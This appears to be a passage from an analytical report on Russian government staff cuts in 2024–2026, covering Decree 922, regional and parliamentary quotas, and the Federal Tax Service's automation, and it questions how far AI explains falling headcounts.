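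The worked example is a fairer test for a single ministry. At the same assumed cost per employee, removing 43 posts would save about 65 million roubles a year, or 107,000 for each of the 600 users. If checking and new work absorb half of the freed time, the saving falls to about 54,000 per user. A ministry that spends more than this on licences, computing, security, training and support loses money on the tool, even if it converts all the remaining freed time into removed posts.

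If the ministry cuts no posts, it pays for AI on top of its existing payroll. Quicker decisions or better checks on spending may still make AI good value, but the case for it would then rest on those benefits and not on a smaller staff. The British evaluations don't establish whether Copilot was worth the money. In the cross-government survey, 85% of users agreed that it was good value for their organisation, but they were not paying for it. The business department left its value-for-money assessment out of the published evaluation because it was unfinished.

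Introducing AI also takes staff time. The Government Digital Service found that training was essential and that some employees were too busy with their normal work to learn the tool properly. Grigorenko made a similar point about Russia in July, when he warned against the illusion that somebody will deliver a finished service that simply works. An agency therefore pays for the tools and training first, and may need slightly more working hours during that period. If it cut posts at the start because it expected savings, it would have fewer people to do the existing work while staff learned to use the tools.

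## How Russia removes government posts

A Russian agency loses posts whenever a higher authority lowers its staff limit, the maximum number of posts it may have, even if the agency's work takes as much time as before. In the cuts of 2024–2026, presidents, governors and parliamentary managers mostly set a percentage first and left the agencies to decide which posts to cut.

### Staff limits, staff lists and dismissal

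The government sets the staff limit for most federal ministries and agencies. The president sets it for those that report directly to him, such as the interior and foreign ministries, and regional authorities set it for their own offices. The head of each agency approves a staff list showing every post, its department and its pay. The list must stay within the limit and the pay budget that comes with it. Vacant posts also count towards the limit.

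When the limit falls, the head signs an order approving a shorter staff list from a certain date. If a post on the old list is vacant, nothing more needs to happen. If somebody holds it, the 2004 law on the state civil service gives that person several protections:

1. The agency must give written notice at least two months ahead.
2. During that time it must offer the employee any suitable vacant post it has.
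3. If two people could fill one remaining post, the better qualified and more experienced has priority.
4. An employee who refuses the offer, or for whom there is no suitable post, leaves with four months' pay and payment for unused leave.

Municipal servants come under the Labour Code instead. They normally receive one month's average pay, and further payments for a month or two if they don't find work.

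The order of cuts matters because an agency must offer its vacant posts to employees whose own posts are removed. An agency with enough vacancies can meet its target by removing only those, without dismissing anyone. But if vacancies cover only part of the target, removing them first leaves fewer posts to offer the employees whose posts are removed next.

### Decree 922

President Putin signed Decree 922 on 29 October 2024. Its very long title describes it as a measure to improve the pay of certain federal civil servants, and the staff cut is the means of paying for this. Novosibirsk region's justice ministry, in its *Перечень важнейших правовых актов* (2024), summarised the main terms:

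- **Bodies covered:** the local branches of federal agencies, the staffs of federal general and commercial courts, and the regional offices of the department that runs the courts' administration.
- **Size of the cut:** at least 10% of the staff limit.
- **Procedure:** heads of agencies propose the cuts, and the government considers the proposals by 31 March 2025.
- **Exemption:** branches in the Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed.
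- **Money saved:** it goes into bonuses.

The summary does not mention AI or automation. The Moscow Times' *Russia Preparing Mass Government Layoff* (2024), drawing on Kommersant's reporting, gives 1 July 2025 as the deadline for the cut itself.

The decree does not cover the central offices of ministries. The Finance Ministry's AI pilots are for central-office work, so the decree and the pilots mostly affect different people. The tax service is an exception within the ministry's system, because most of its staff work in local branches.

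About 400,000 people worked in the local branches of federal agencies in 2024. If the staff limit was close to that number, a 10% cut meant about 40,000 posts. Local staff earned an average of 60,300 roubles a month, 45% less than staff in the agencies' central offices. The Moscow Times reported that this average could rise to as much as 80,000 roubles, depending on how many posts were cut. If 10% of employees left and the rest shared their pay, the average would rise only to 67,000 roubles. Reaching 80,000 would require a cut of about a quarter or money from elsewhere, such as pay budgeted for vacant posts.

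The 10% cut applies to an agency's staff limit, not to the number of people it employs. An agency with a limit of 1,000 and 900 employees could therefore comply by cutting its 100 vacant posts. Kommersant expected some agencies to do this.

It is hard to tell how many people left because of the decree. When Russian outlets returned to it in November 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, they repeated the 10% target without giving a result. Full compliance could have involved 40,000 dismissals or very few.

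The Moscow Times also described an earlier round of cuts, which began in 2019. About 10% of federal government employees lost their jobs while the state was introducing digital systems, and the authorities later suspended the cuts because of the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. Russian officials were thus linking smaller staffs to new technology well before today's language models.

### The parliamentary staffs

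On 6 November 2026 the business news outlet RBC reported, citing only anonymous sources, that both chambers of parliament would reduce their staffs. Two sources in the State Duma said the cut would be about 15% and three others said 15–20%, according to Псковская Лента Новостей's *В Госдуме и Совфеде сократят штатную численность сотрудников на 15-20%* (2026). One source in the Federation Council, the upper house, gave 10–15% for that chamber. Коммерсантъ, citing its own source, put the figure at 10%.

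Neither chamber has published a recent staff total. The Duma had 1,482 posts in February 2011, according to its speaker at the time, and the state statistics service counted 1,815 civil servants there in 2012. The Federation Council had 850 staff in 2016. If those numbers are still roughly right, the Duma would lose between 220 and 360 posts and the Federation Council between 85 and 130.

RBC's sources said the chambers of parliament were acting under Decree 922 of 2024, and Vesti repeated this, but the decree covers local branches and courts, not parliament. The chambers may be following its example voluntarily, or they may have received a separate instruction. The difference affects the budget, because the decree turns the savings into bonuses, whereas Kommersant reported that parliament aimed to save public money.

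None of these accounts included AI among the reasons. The only new software they mentioned was for recruitment. The Duma will use Poseidon, a state anti-corruption system, to check the income and property of deputies' assistants, who must also pass a computer test on the constitution and other laws. According to The Moscow Times' *В Госдуме и Совфеде задумали сократить до 20% штата сотрудников аппарата* (2026), many deputies could not take on assistants until they had passed. In the short run, this requirement may leave deputies with fewer people to prepare notes on bills, but not because software has taken over the work.

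### What the state saves when a post goes

The Federation Council source said nobody would "cut to the quick", because paying severance and unused leave would cost a huge amount. The chamber would rely on vacancies and people close to retirement.

That argument is right for a single budget year but much weaker after it. A civil servant who earns 60,300 roubles a month and is given notice on 1 January works until the end of February, then receives four months' pay. Leaving aside social contributions and unused leave, the agency saves ten months' pay that year and spends four, a net saving of about 362,000 roubles. In the second year it saves the full 724,000. If the employee leaves at the end of August, the compensation equals the savings by the end of December, and if they leave later, it exceeds that year's savings. But the agency always recovers the compensation within four months of the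 departure.

Deleting a vacant post costs nothing in compensation, but usually saves less, since nobody was drawing the salary. The effect depends on what the agency was doing with the money:

- If it left the money unspent, actual spending stays the same. Only the planned budget falls.
- If it used the money for bonuses, as Russian agencies often do, the budget saves only by taking those bonuses away from the remaining staff.
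- If the agency may keep the money, as under Decree 922, the budget saves nothing.

The state gains something in each case, because the agency can no longer fill the post. This saves future spending if the agency was about to recruit, but saves little in practice if it had been trying and failing to recruit for three years.

Retirement falls in between, because an agency that doesn't replace a retiree saves a whole salary without paying four months' compensation. The drawback is that the cuts depend on employees' ages. The agency may lose the people whose work it most needs, and their colleagues, or perhaps an AI tool, will have to take that work over.

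### Cuts in the regions

Nizhny Novgorod region, east of Moscow, is the best documented case. In June 2026 Kommersant's regional edition reported a plan to cut about 15% of civil servants and 10% of staff in subordinate institutions by the end of September because of the region's budget difficulties. The regional government denied it (Долинина, 2026, *Число чиновников и бюджетников хотят сократить в Нижегородской области*), but the report was evidently closer to the truth than the denial. On 25 November Governor Gleb Nikitin said that the region had cut 550 civil servants, or 11%, during the year (НИА Нижний Новгород, 2026, *550 госслужащих сократили в Нижегородской области за год*).

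In October, Nikitin also announced a 15% cut in state and municipal servants for 2027. The announcement followed the first discussion of a regional budget with revenue of 300.7 billion roubles and spending of 330.6 billion, according to Печерский (2026), in *Штат госслужащих сократят на 15% в Нижегородской области*. Nikitin said the region had to make hard and unpopular decisions and would begin with government bodies. НИА Нижний Новгород's *Число госслужащих в Нижегородской области уменьшится на 15%* (2026) adds that Nizhny Novgorod's city hall plans to cut its own staff by 10–15%.

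It is unclear whether the 15% comes on top of the 11%. If it does, the region will have about 24% fewer civil servants than at the start of 2026. Besides money, the reasons Nikitin gave in November were an "internal clean-up", reorganisation and higher productivity from each employee. AI could help raise productivity, but he did not mention it. He admitted that the cuts were hurting morale, which suggests that they went beyond vacant posts.

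The reasoning closest to Siluanov's comes from Krasnoyarsk region, in Siberia. Governor Mikhail Kotyukov said in October that staff numbers would gradually fall because some government functions were moving into digital form, though there would be no fewer tasks. He wanted wider use of modern services and less bureaucracy, and told the head of the regional government to propose how to reduce staff by 15%, Российская газета reported. "Digital form" could include AI, but it could also mean an online application form or a shared database. Kotyukov did not estimate how many hours any of these would save.

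In Khabarovsk region, in the Far East, Governor Dmitry Demeshin complained that ministries were blaming each other to avoid responsibility. Дмитракова (2026), in *Демешин сократит 15% чиновников в правительстве Хабаровского края*, reported that he would cut the regional government's senior staff by 15% and merge several ministries, including housing with energy and forestry with natural resources. ДВ-РОСС's *Демешин анонсировал сокращение числа хабаровских чиновников на 15%* (2026) described the 15% cut as applying to officials in general. It also reported that Demeshin would watch whether departments removed managers or ordinary specialists, a sensible precaution because managers draw up the new staff lists.

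Two other regions have set targets in money. Южный федеральный's *В Астраханской области планируют сократить расходы на чиновников и госаппарат* (2026) reports that Astrakhan region, on the Caspian Sea, plans to reduce officials' pay by 347.2 million roubles over 2026–2030. It expects to save over a billion roubles by moving the administrative work of public institutions into shared centres and centralised accounting offices. Kuzbass, a coal-mining region in Siberia, has cut spending on its government bodies by 25%, according to НИА-Федерация's *Расходы на содержание органов власти в Кузбассе сократили на 25%* (2026). Its governor, Ilya Seredyuk, said that with a deficit of 26 billion roubles in the 2027 draft budget, the priority was to pay public-sector workers on time, including those in health and education. Kuzbass is therefore protecting most of the public sector, in Siluanov's literal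 sense of the term, while spending less on officials.

| Body or region | Cut | Reasons given | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal branches and courts (Decree 922) | At least 10% of the staff limit | Higher pay for remaining staff | No |
| State Duma | 15–20%, according to unnamed sources | Saving money, Decree 922 | No |
| Federation Council | 10% or 10–15%, according to unnamed sources | Saving money, Decree 922 | No |
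| Nizhny Novgorod region | 11% in 2026, 15% planned for 2027 | Deficit, reorganisation, productivity | No |
| Krasnoyarsk region | 15% | Digital functions, less bureaucracy | No |
| Khabarovsk region | 15% | Overlapping functions, poor results | No |
| Astrakhan region | 347.2 million roubles of pay over 2026–2030 | Lower administrative costs | No |
| Kuzbass | 25% of spending on government bodies | Deficit, protecting public-sector wages | No |

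In June, Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov said that the public sector was being reorganised and that some regions had "objective reasons" for this, but that there would be no mass cuts (Infox.ru, *Котяков: В бюджетном секторе идут реорганизационные процессы*, 2026). Whether the autumn plans contradict him depends on how many of the posts to be removed are vacant.

### The pressure on budgets

Nikitin explained the Nizhny Novgorod cuts most directly on 27 November, when he told local businesspeople that the region's revenue was falling while its spending kept rising. НИА Нижний Новгород quoted him as saying that the authorities would "first of all save on ourselves".

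The savings are small relative to the deficits. If 550 people were 11% of the region's civil servants, about 4,450 remain, and cutting another 15% would remove about 670. That would save about a billion roubles a year, at the 1.5 million per civil servant assumed earlier, against a deficit of 29.9 billion. Cutting municipal servants as well would save more, but not enough to close the gap.

Cutting posts would also do little to reduce the federal deficit. The 2027–2029 draft budget has a deficit of about 2% of GDP, or more than 4 trillion roubles a year. Removing 40,000 filled posts in local branches would save around 38 billion roubles a year, less than 1% of the deficit, based on 2024 pay plus social contributions of about 30%. But Decree 922 gives the pay back as bonuses. Governors and ministers probably cut officials partly for political reasons, because it is easier to ask voters or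 businesses to accept higher taxes and fewer subsidies after the state has visibly cut its own staff.

Siluanov's remarks on the budget that October were about much larger sums. On the 12th he told the Duma's budget committee that the government had reviewed its decisions so as to get more from the money that finances the public sector. It had also looked at targeting social support, choosing which construction projects to finish first and limiting the cost of subsidised loans, ПРАЙМ reported. He was using "public sector" for something the whole budget pays for, which slightly supports the view that he also meant the term broadly on the 22nd, when he spoke of AI and public-sector staff numbers.

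In the Duma on 29 October, Siluanov was asked whether the law could already provide for returning increased taxes to their old rates. He replied that if particular kinds of spending fell, it would be fair to raise the question of lower taxes. He saw no point in discussing it yet and said the government could deal with it in a future three-year budget (ПРАЙМ). He did not mention staff. On the figures above, even a large cut in the civil service would pay for only a very small tax reduction.

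The federal government also presses the regions to save money. In September ПРАЙМ reported that the Finance Ministry was continuously working with them to make spending more efficient and balance budgets.

### Attributing a fall in staff to AI

Putin signed Decree 922 nearly eight months before the Finance Ministry agreed with Sber to develop AI for the budget process. The governors of Khabarovsk, Nizhny Novgorod and Krasnoyarsk regions announced their cuts before Siluanov's remark of 22 October, without waiting for a trial to show how much work AI could take over.

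The percentages also look like quotas. Three regions with different economies and problems all settled on 15%. If they had calculated the cuts from hours saved, the figures would probably vary by region and department, with larger cuts where staff process standard documents and smaller ones where they inspect buildings or negotiate. But Demeshin named his figure first, then gave the ministries until 29 October to submit new staff lists. In late October, the politician Vladislav Davankov also proposed a round number, cutting officials by a third.

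Other changes are reducing the work itself. Ведомости reported on 27 November that federal bodies are to drop about 40% of the reporting forms that regions had listed. Dropping a report saves officials all the time they spent compiling it, while using AI to draft it would still leave them a draft to check. Merging ministries can also remove duplicate legal, personnel and accounting units. Российская газета described such mergers in June as part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork. If an office introduces AI in the same year as these changes, its records will show less work per employee but not which change was responsible.

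Suppose an agency is allowed 1,000 posts and has 900 employees in 2026. It introduces AI, and by 2028 it is allowed 850 posts, all of them filled. Its staff has fallen by 50 people, or 5.6%, although a headline could truthfully report a 15% cut in posts after the introduction of AI. The other 100 posts were empty before the software arrived. Someone would still have to check whether AI now does the work of those 50 people, colleagues work longer hours to do it, or a backlog is growing.

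Even if AI didn't cause these cuts, they may lead agencies to adopt it, because an agency that has to lose 15% of its posts has a strong reason to try any tool that might help the remaining staff cope. A governor who expects AI tools to improve may also choose to cut 15% of posts instead of 10%. Kotyukov's comments about digital functions are consistent with that, although he didn't say how he arrived at his number.

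A uniform quota makes AI's effect on staffing easier to measure. Local branches of the same agency do similar work under the same order, so if some receive an AI tool a year before others, researchers can compare them. They would need each branch's filled posts, completed cases, backlog and errors from before and after the cut. If the branches with AI kept up with their work and the others fell behind, the tool probably helped them manage with fewer staff. To show that the tool caused the cut, researchers would also need to find that branches with AI gave up more filled posts than the order required.

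## Staff cuts and automation at the Federal Tax Service

The Federal Tax Service, an agency under the Finance Ministry, is the closest Russian test of Siluanov's idea. Since 2010 it has automated much of its work and lost a large part of its staff. But most of that automation is conventional software, and staff numbers fell fastest several years after the main systems were in place.

### The headcount since 2010

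Daniil Egorov, head of the service since January 2020, said it had 167,000 employees in 2010 and has 92,000 now, Эксперт reported on 2 October 2026 in *Численность сотрудников ФНС с 2010 года сократилась почти вдвое*.

Other outlets turned this into two figures that disagree. Lenta.ru's *Ключевое российское ведомство резко урезало штат* (2026) gives the fall as 45% under its headline and as "almost one and a half times" in its opening sentence. A 45% fall leaves 55 of every 100 employees, while a one-and-a-half-fold fall leaves 67. Egorov's own numbers settle it:

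> (167,000 − 92,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 45%
>
> 167,000 ÷ 92,000 ≈ 1.8

The 45% figure is correct, which means the staff shrank 1.8-fold. A 1.5-fold reduction would have been correct at the end of 2025, when the service had just over 112,000 employees, down from 167,000, so perhaps a journalist used an older figure.

The figures for the later years come from the service's annual presentations, *Итоги деятельности ФНС России*. Those for 2020–2023 are from the 2023 edition, and those for 2024 and 2025 are from the editions for those years. The table combines the figures for the central and local offices.

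| Year | Approved posts | People in post | Share of posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Not given | 167,000 (Egorov) | – |
| 2020 | 162,048 | 144,177 | 89% |
| 2021 | 145,820 | 130,798 | 90% |
| 2022 | 148,393 | 130,151 | 88% |
| 2023 | 148,058 | 125,659 | 85% |
| 2024 | Over 146,000 | Not given | – |
| 2025 | Not given | Over 112,000 | – |
| October 2026 | Not given | 92,000 (Egorov) | – |

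The 2024 edition lists 146,000 "employees", but that figure is in line with earlier years' totals for approved posts, not filled ones. The 2025 edition lists 112,000 actual staff. Comparing the two figures suggests a one-year drop of 34,000 that almost certainly didn't happen.

Egorov's 2010 figure of 167,000 may also count approved posts rather than employees, since it is close to the number of approved posts in 2020 and well above the number of employees. If so, and if 89% of the posts were filled, about 149,000 people worked there in 2010 and the number of employees has fallen by 38%, which is still a large cut.

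About 52,000 of the 75,000 job cuts came after 2020, including about 20,000 in the first nine months of 2026. In 2021 the number of posts in local offices fell by 10.2%, which appears to reflect the 10% quota from an earlier round of federal cuts rather than a new computer system.

### How software took over the work

In a draft report on the service's results for 2020, Egorov said its large-scale digitalisation had begun ten years earlier. Several later systems removed different kinds of manual work.

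The Federal Tax Service's automation began with electronic filing. Inspectors used to receive paper returns at a counter or by post, and staff then typed or scanned the figures into a database and corrected any that were misread. Now the taxpayer's accounting program produces a file in a fixed format, and the service's software checks that the required fields are filled and loads the figures. Russia made electronic returns compulsory for nearly all VAT payers in 2014. By 2025, taxpayers were filing 95.4% of all returns electronically, so there can be little typing left to eliminate.

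The service then began matching VAT invoices automatically in 2015. Suppose company A sells goods to company B for 1 million roubles plus 220,000 of VAT. A owes the state the 220,000, and B may deduct the same amount from its own VAT bill. Both companies must submit their sales and purchase ledgers with their returns. The software looks for B's purchase among A's sales by comparing the companies' tax numbers and the invoice number, date and amount. If A has not declared the sale, the software flags the gap, and the service asks the companies to explain it. Before this, inspectors requested copies of invoices from one company and asked the other company's tax office to check them.

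On 1 February 2026, mismatches came to 0.49% of all VAT deductions by value. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a small remainder, though a fictitious sale will still match if both companies declare it. The Federal Tax Service's official biography *Daniil Egorov* says Egorov was responsible for developing the matching system when he was deputy head. The system was a great success for tax collection, but its effect on staffing is probably smaller than its scale suggests, because inspectors could only ever compare a small share of the country's invoices by hand and nobody did most of this work before.

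During the 2010s, the Federal Tax Service replaced its separate local databases with a shared information system, AIS Nalog-3. Before that, staff had to transfer a file when a taxpayer moved and write to another office for information about a company registered there. With one national database and central data processing, an employee in any region can open the same record. The change also allowed the service to move the printing and posting of tax notices out of local offices. More than 90% of citizens now receive their notices electronically.

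The single tax account, introduced in January 2023, removed the more tedious job of correcting payments made with the wrong budget code. Accountants used to pay each tax with a separate code, and the codes kept changing. If one was wrong, an inspector had to find the payment, identify the mistake and send it back. Companies now pay into one account and the service's software divides the money. In Гринкевич and Тимаков's interview *Даниил Егоров — о том, как ускорить экономику* (2026), Egorov said that errors had fallen tenfold. The change also created work at first, as more than 40,000 employees took a course in 2023 on using the information system with the new account.

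Pre-filled returns and simplified deductions affect ordinary citizens. To claim a deduction for medical treatment, for example, people used to collect receipts and contracts, which an inspector checked before the service refunded part of their income tax. Since 2021 the service has been replacing this process with applications it fills in from data it already holds. About 70% of citizens now get their deductions without supporting documents, in ten days instead of four months or more, according to Вести.ru's *В ФНС пообещали полностью автоматизировать налоговые вычеты к 2028 году*. Egorov promised automatic deductions for everybody by 2028. РИА Новости's *ФНС в 2027 году завершит перевод всех льгот для физлиц* (2026) reported that tax reliefs for individuals, which are separate from deductions, are to become fully electronic in 2027.

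Egorov told Grinkevich and Timakov that this kind of saving has limits, because the service often takes over a task from a citizen and automates it, so the work moves rather than disappears. Work can also move from the service to businesses. The simplified deductions depend on clinics and fitness clubs voluntarily sending in data about their customers' payments, and VAT matching depends on companies' accountants keeping ledgers in the right format. A fall in the tax service's headcount therefore overstates the labour saved across the country.

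### The part played by AI

None of these systems needs a language model or machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. A program can match two invoices by comparing their fields and calculate a deduction by applying a formula a programmer wrote. The service had already lost 41,000 of the 75,000 employees by the end of 2023, when language models had been in wide use for only about a year.

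Officials and journalists don't always distinguish AI from software robots. In September 2026 Pavel Labaznov, head of the service's modernisation department, described its tools to Vesti. Верпета's *Цифровизация ФНС* (2026) presented the main result, that 112 software robots had replaced the routine work of 3,864 employees, as an example of digital technology "including artificial intelligence". Such a robot is a program that follows fixed steps to copy data between screens and press buttons as a clerk would, and it is usually not AI.

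The number of employees is doubtful too. The 2024 edition of the annual results lists 50 new robots with a "potential" saving of 1,725 person-years, and the 2025 edition lists 28 with a potential saving of 967. The ratio is almost the same each time:

> 1,725 ÷ 50 = 34.5
>
> 967 ÷ 28 ≈ 34.5
>
> 3,864 ÷ 112 = 34.5

Robots that do different jobs would not each save the same amount of work. Officials seem to have multiplied the number of robots by a standard 34.5 person-years, which may have come from measuring a few early robots. If so, the 3,864 figure is an estimate of what the robots could save rather than a count of people whose jobs they took over.

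The service also uses process mining, which traces a document's path from its time stamps in a computer system to show where it waits or goes back for correction. By the service's count, this had cut labour by 115,000 person-days a year by 2024, the equivalent of 500 full-time employees working 230 days a year. Most of the reduction (91,000 days) came from one procedure, recovering tax debts from individuals' property. In 2025 the service added task mining, which records how employees use their computers and lets managers compare offices. Both methods help people find waste, but someone then has to change the procedure.

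The tax service's chatbot comes closer to AI. In 2025 it held 1.8 million conversations and was right in 94% of those that staff checked. It draws on 2,439 prepared answers, so it probably uses machine learning to recognise questions but does not write its own answers as a language model does. If each conversation spared an employee a five-minute telephone call, the bot would save about 80 employees' working time.

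Even if every claim is correct and none of the savings overlap, the robots, process mining and the chatbot together might account for the work of about 4,400 posts. That is about 6% of the fall in staff since 2010 and 22% of the 20,000 who left in 2026, though part of the saving came earlier.

Language models are new to the Federal Tax Service. The service showed AI assistants for paperwork at the Finance Ministry's October session, and Labaznov spoke of "big plans" for processing taxpayers' documents and preparing analysis. Neither the service nor Egorov has attributed a specific number of job cuts to language models.

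### Other reasons for the fall

Reorganisation explains part of the fall in staff. Under the old three-level structure, local inspectorates reported to a regional directorate, which reported to Moscow, and each inspectorate had its own head, lawyers, accountants and personnel staff. By the end of 2023 the service had moved 56 regions to two levels by merging the inspectorates into the regional directorates. This removes managers and support staff even if the tax work stays the same. A shared database makes such mergers much easier, so automation contributed to these cuts, but a manager still had to decide on each merger.

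Pay matters at least as much as automation. Between 2021 and 2023, the service's approved posts rose by about 2,200, while the number of people in them fell by about 5,100. The increase in posts suggests that the service did not need fewer people, and it was evidently struggling to fill its posts. Annual turnover in local offices was between 9% and 12% in those years, compared with 7.7% in 2020.

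Egorov gave pay as a reason for the latest cut. The service will use the money it saves to keep its strong employees, and Эксперт quotes him as saying "I have no other options", because the best and most mobile would otherwise leave. Decree 922 also trades posts for pay, but its 10% minimum cannot explain the size of the cut. The service could have met that minimum without dismissing anybody, since it would still have had about 131,000 of its 146,000 posts and it employed only 112,000 people at the end of 2025.

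The service went much further than the regions that settled on 15%, and apparently took more care. Egorov said that preparation took almost two years. Officials calculated the staff needed for each function in each region from the workload, the number of operations and local economic conditions. Large regions have the most work but also the most expensive labour, so the service is setting up centralised units where costs are lowest to handle cases from the whole country. An employee in a cheaper region can process a Moscow company's documents. This is probably the best Russian example of automation reducing the number of posts, because the shared system let the service pool scattered hours of work in one place.

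Changes in the law have also reduced the service's work. Since the beginning of 2026 it has been able to collect undisputed debts directly from citizens' bank accounts after a warning, whereas previously it had to go to court. According to Кашеварова's *В ФНС сообщили о сокращении налоговых споров в судах* (2026), Egorov said that the number of cases against debtors had dropped from about 4 million to about 120,000. If each case had taken tax officials one hour, which may well be an underestimate, the change would save the time of some 2,100 employees, more than half the saving the service claims for all its robots. The number of debtors has also fallen 3.2-fold in three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число налоговых должников в России за три года снизилось в 3,2 раза* (2026).

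The service has also taken on new work. It took over the collection of social insurance contributions in 2017, and it now also runs the national population register and issues electronic signatures, 5.5 million of them in 2025. It has opened 72 offices with 2,200 staff in the Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed, according to ФНС России's *Отчет об исполнении плана деятельности Федеральной налоговой службы за 2025 год*. These added duties make the fall in headcount more impressive. They may also explain why the service shrank fairly slowly in the 2010s, when it was building its most important systems, since the staff time those systems saved could have gone into new work.

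### The workload of those who remain

Revenue has kept growing, but it is an imperfect measure of the service's output. The service collected 61.2 trillion roubles in 2025, 8.8% more than in 2024, but average prices rose by 8.7%, so almost all of that growth was inflation. Калинина reported in *ФНС отчиталась об увеличении налоговых поступлений* (2026) that receipts rose by another 11%, to 54.6 trillion roubles, in the first ten months of 2026. Part of that growth came from January's VAT increase, which took no extra effort by inspectors. The figures give no sign so far that the staff cuts have damaged collection.

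The number of taxpayers per employee is a better measure of workload. At the end of 2025, the registers held 3.2 million companies and 4.9 million sole traders, or about 72 for each employee. With 92,000 employees and unchanged registers, there would be 88 for each, an increase of 22% in less than a year. Employees are not necessarily working 22% harder, because much of the routine contact with taxpayers is now automated. But the remaining cases may be more difficult, since software handles the simple ones.

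Egorov told Lenta.ru that specialisation and automation would prevent overload by removing excess work, "so that we don't end up with an overloaded employee". This is a statement of intent, and the service would need to publish 2026 figures on overtime, backlogs and resignations before anyone could check the result. The latest turnover data are from 2023, before the steepest fall in staff numbers.

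The share of local staff with more than 15 years' service rose from 43% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, according to the annual results. The tax service has evidently been losing newer employees or hiring fewer of them. Experienced staff can probably handle more cases each, but the trend may be a risk because many of them will retire within the next decade or two.

### What other agencies lack

The tax service could automate so much because the law requires millions of companies to submit the same facts in the same format and penalises those that don't. Most other offices receive letters, complaints, reports and draft laws that people have written in their own words.

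Tax officials also have two records of many events. A buyer and a seller both report a sale, and an employer reports the salary on which an employee owes tax. A computer can find a discrepancy without determining which record is correct. A labour inspector or an official who oversees children's homes has no second record of this kind, and often has to visit to find out what happened.

Tax rules also usually produce a number, so software can calculate the tax due from the facts and another program can check the result. Software cannot calculate in the same way whether a region should build a hospital or a bridge. Even within the tax service, central-office experts rejected 37 of the 135 robots that local staff proposed in 2025, in some cases because the operation wasn't routine.

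The tax service's last advantage is its size. It can spread the cost of one program over tens of millions of taxpayers. Thousands of its employees also do the same tasks, so the hours saved by automation add up to whole posts more easily than in a small department of specialists. The Treasury, the customs service and the property registry resemble the tax service in most of these respects and could plausibly follow it.

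Language models may matter more to the rest of government than they have to the tax service, because they can extract facts from an ordinary letter when there is no standard form. They cannot, however, supply a second record to check those facts against if none exists. Labaznov's plan to use language models on taxpayers' documents should be an early test, since inspectors could compare what the model extracts with data the service already holds.

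## Which work AI could take over and which would stay with officials

Russian politicians who disagree about replacing officials with AI are mostly talking about different kinds of work. Those who expect cuts point to routine paperwork, while those who object point to lawmaking, decisions and contact with citizens. Both can be right, because if AI prepares the papers and officials still make every decision, the state may need fewer officials without AI taking over any official's whole job.

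### Davankov's proposal to cut a third

Vladislav Davankov, a deputy speaker of the State Duma from the New People party, told Vesti on 29 October that it was realistic to cut the number of officials by a third "already today" and give all routine work to AI. He said former officials would move to private firms, which are short of staff, and earn more there.

Davankov gave no calculation for the figure, and it is hard to reach one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of staff use AI and that checking and new work absorb half of the time saved. Then AI could free at most 30% of all working time, even if it did everything its users do now. If every official used it and nothing was absorbed, a third would be possible, but only if routine work filled a large part of the week. At the 71% saving that Borisova expects for assigning documents, the share would have to be:

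> 0.333 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 47% of working time

The nearest thing to support comes from T1, a Russian IT company. Its experts told municipal leaders near Moscow that the head of a municipality spends up to 40% of working time looking for information, approving finished documents and manually checking whether staff have carried out instructions, according to Время's *Эксперты Т1 рассказали, какую часть работы чиновников можно доверить ИИ*. Saving 71% of that time would free 28% of the head's working time. But 40% is a maximum from a company that sells AI, and each municipality has only one head, so the saving would not make it possible to cut a third of the heads. Labour Minister Kotyakov's estimate that 7.5% of work functions could pass to AI suggests a much smaller effect.

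Davankov proposed only to hand the routine part of the work to AI. His figure would be easier to defend if the state also abolished some of the work, such as reports and permits.

His point about the labour shortage is stronger, since Russia has close to full employment. Staff in the local branches of federal agencies also earned well below the national average of about 88,000 roubles a month in 2024, so many of them could probably earn more elsewhere. But those who can move easily have often already left, as at the tax service.

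The vacancies may not suit the others. In recent years Russian employers have been particularly short of drivers, builders, factory workers and medical staff, whereas officials are more often trained in law, economics or accounting. Many also work in small towns, where the district office is one of the few employers that hire people with such training. A 55-year-old official there is unlikely to learn a manual trade or move to Moscow for work.

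AI may also reduce the demand for office workers in private firms. On the day Davankov spoke, Duma deputy Alexander Ivachev said AI could soon begin gradually replacing employees who work only at a computer, РИА Новости reported. If he is right, former officials would be looking for desk jobs while companies were cutting those jobs.

### Marina Kim's objection

Marina Kim, a State Duma deputy on the committee on digital development and AI, told the state news agency TASS that AI could not replace officials and deputies. Vesti's headline on 19 October attributed this one deputy's view to people "in the State Duma". According to Vesti, she said that AI lacks critical thinking and can never meet moral standards or be as responsible as a person. She accepted that AI might write laws better than deputies do, but said that people would always have to think through how a law affects particular groups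 of citizens.

Her point about critical thinking is the weakest. Current language models can find a contradiction in a draft law or an unsupported claim in a report, often better than an official in a hurry. They can also list the groups a law would affect. Her point about responsibility is harder to answer because it does not depend on how capable the models are. An agency can dismiss an official, a court can convict one, and voters can remove a deputy, but a program cannot be held responsible in any of these ways.

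However, her objection does not contradict Siluanov's statement. She said AI could not replace the whole system of government and all its administrative functions, which he had not suggested. She also called AI a potentially powerful tool for routine and analytical tasks. Automating those tasks might allow a department to employ seven people instead of ten.

The Duma divides the work similarly. Kim's committee plans to give up paper and use an AI agent to analyse bills, its chairman, Alexander Sidyakin, told Life.ru. A few days before her interview, the news agency Deita.ru reported the view from the Duma that AI could assist parliament but not adopt laws in place of people. AI does not threaten the number of deputies, which the constitution fixes at 450, but the staff who read bills and write notes on them have no such protection.

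### Peskov's remark about human treatment

Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's press secretary, said on 28 October that technology would never replace human treatment and human nature. According to RIA Novosti, he was at a meeting of Russia's human-rights ombudsmen, who take up citizens' complaints against the authorities, and was answering a question about the future of their institution. Vesti mentioned the remark at the end of its report on Davankov's proposal, where it looks like the Kremlin's reply, although Peskov had spoken a day earlier.

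The remark makes sense in that setting. A prisoner who complains of violence may need an ombudsman to visit, judge whether frightened witnesses are telling the truth and put pressure on the prison's governor. A language model could not do that, even if it wrote a perfect letter. The argument is much weaker for an official who compares invoices and never meets the people they concern.

Peskov said on 5 November that AI was helping the Kremlin analyse and sort the questions people send to Putin's annual phone-in, RT reported. In recent years there have been more than two million of them, too many for a small staff to read carefully. Without AI, most of the questions may not be considered at all.

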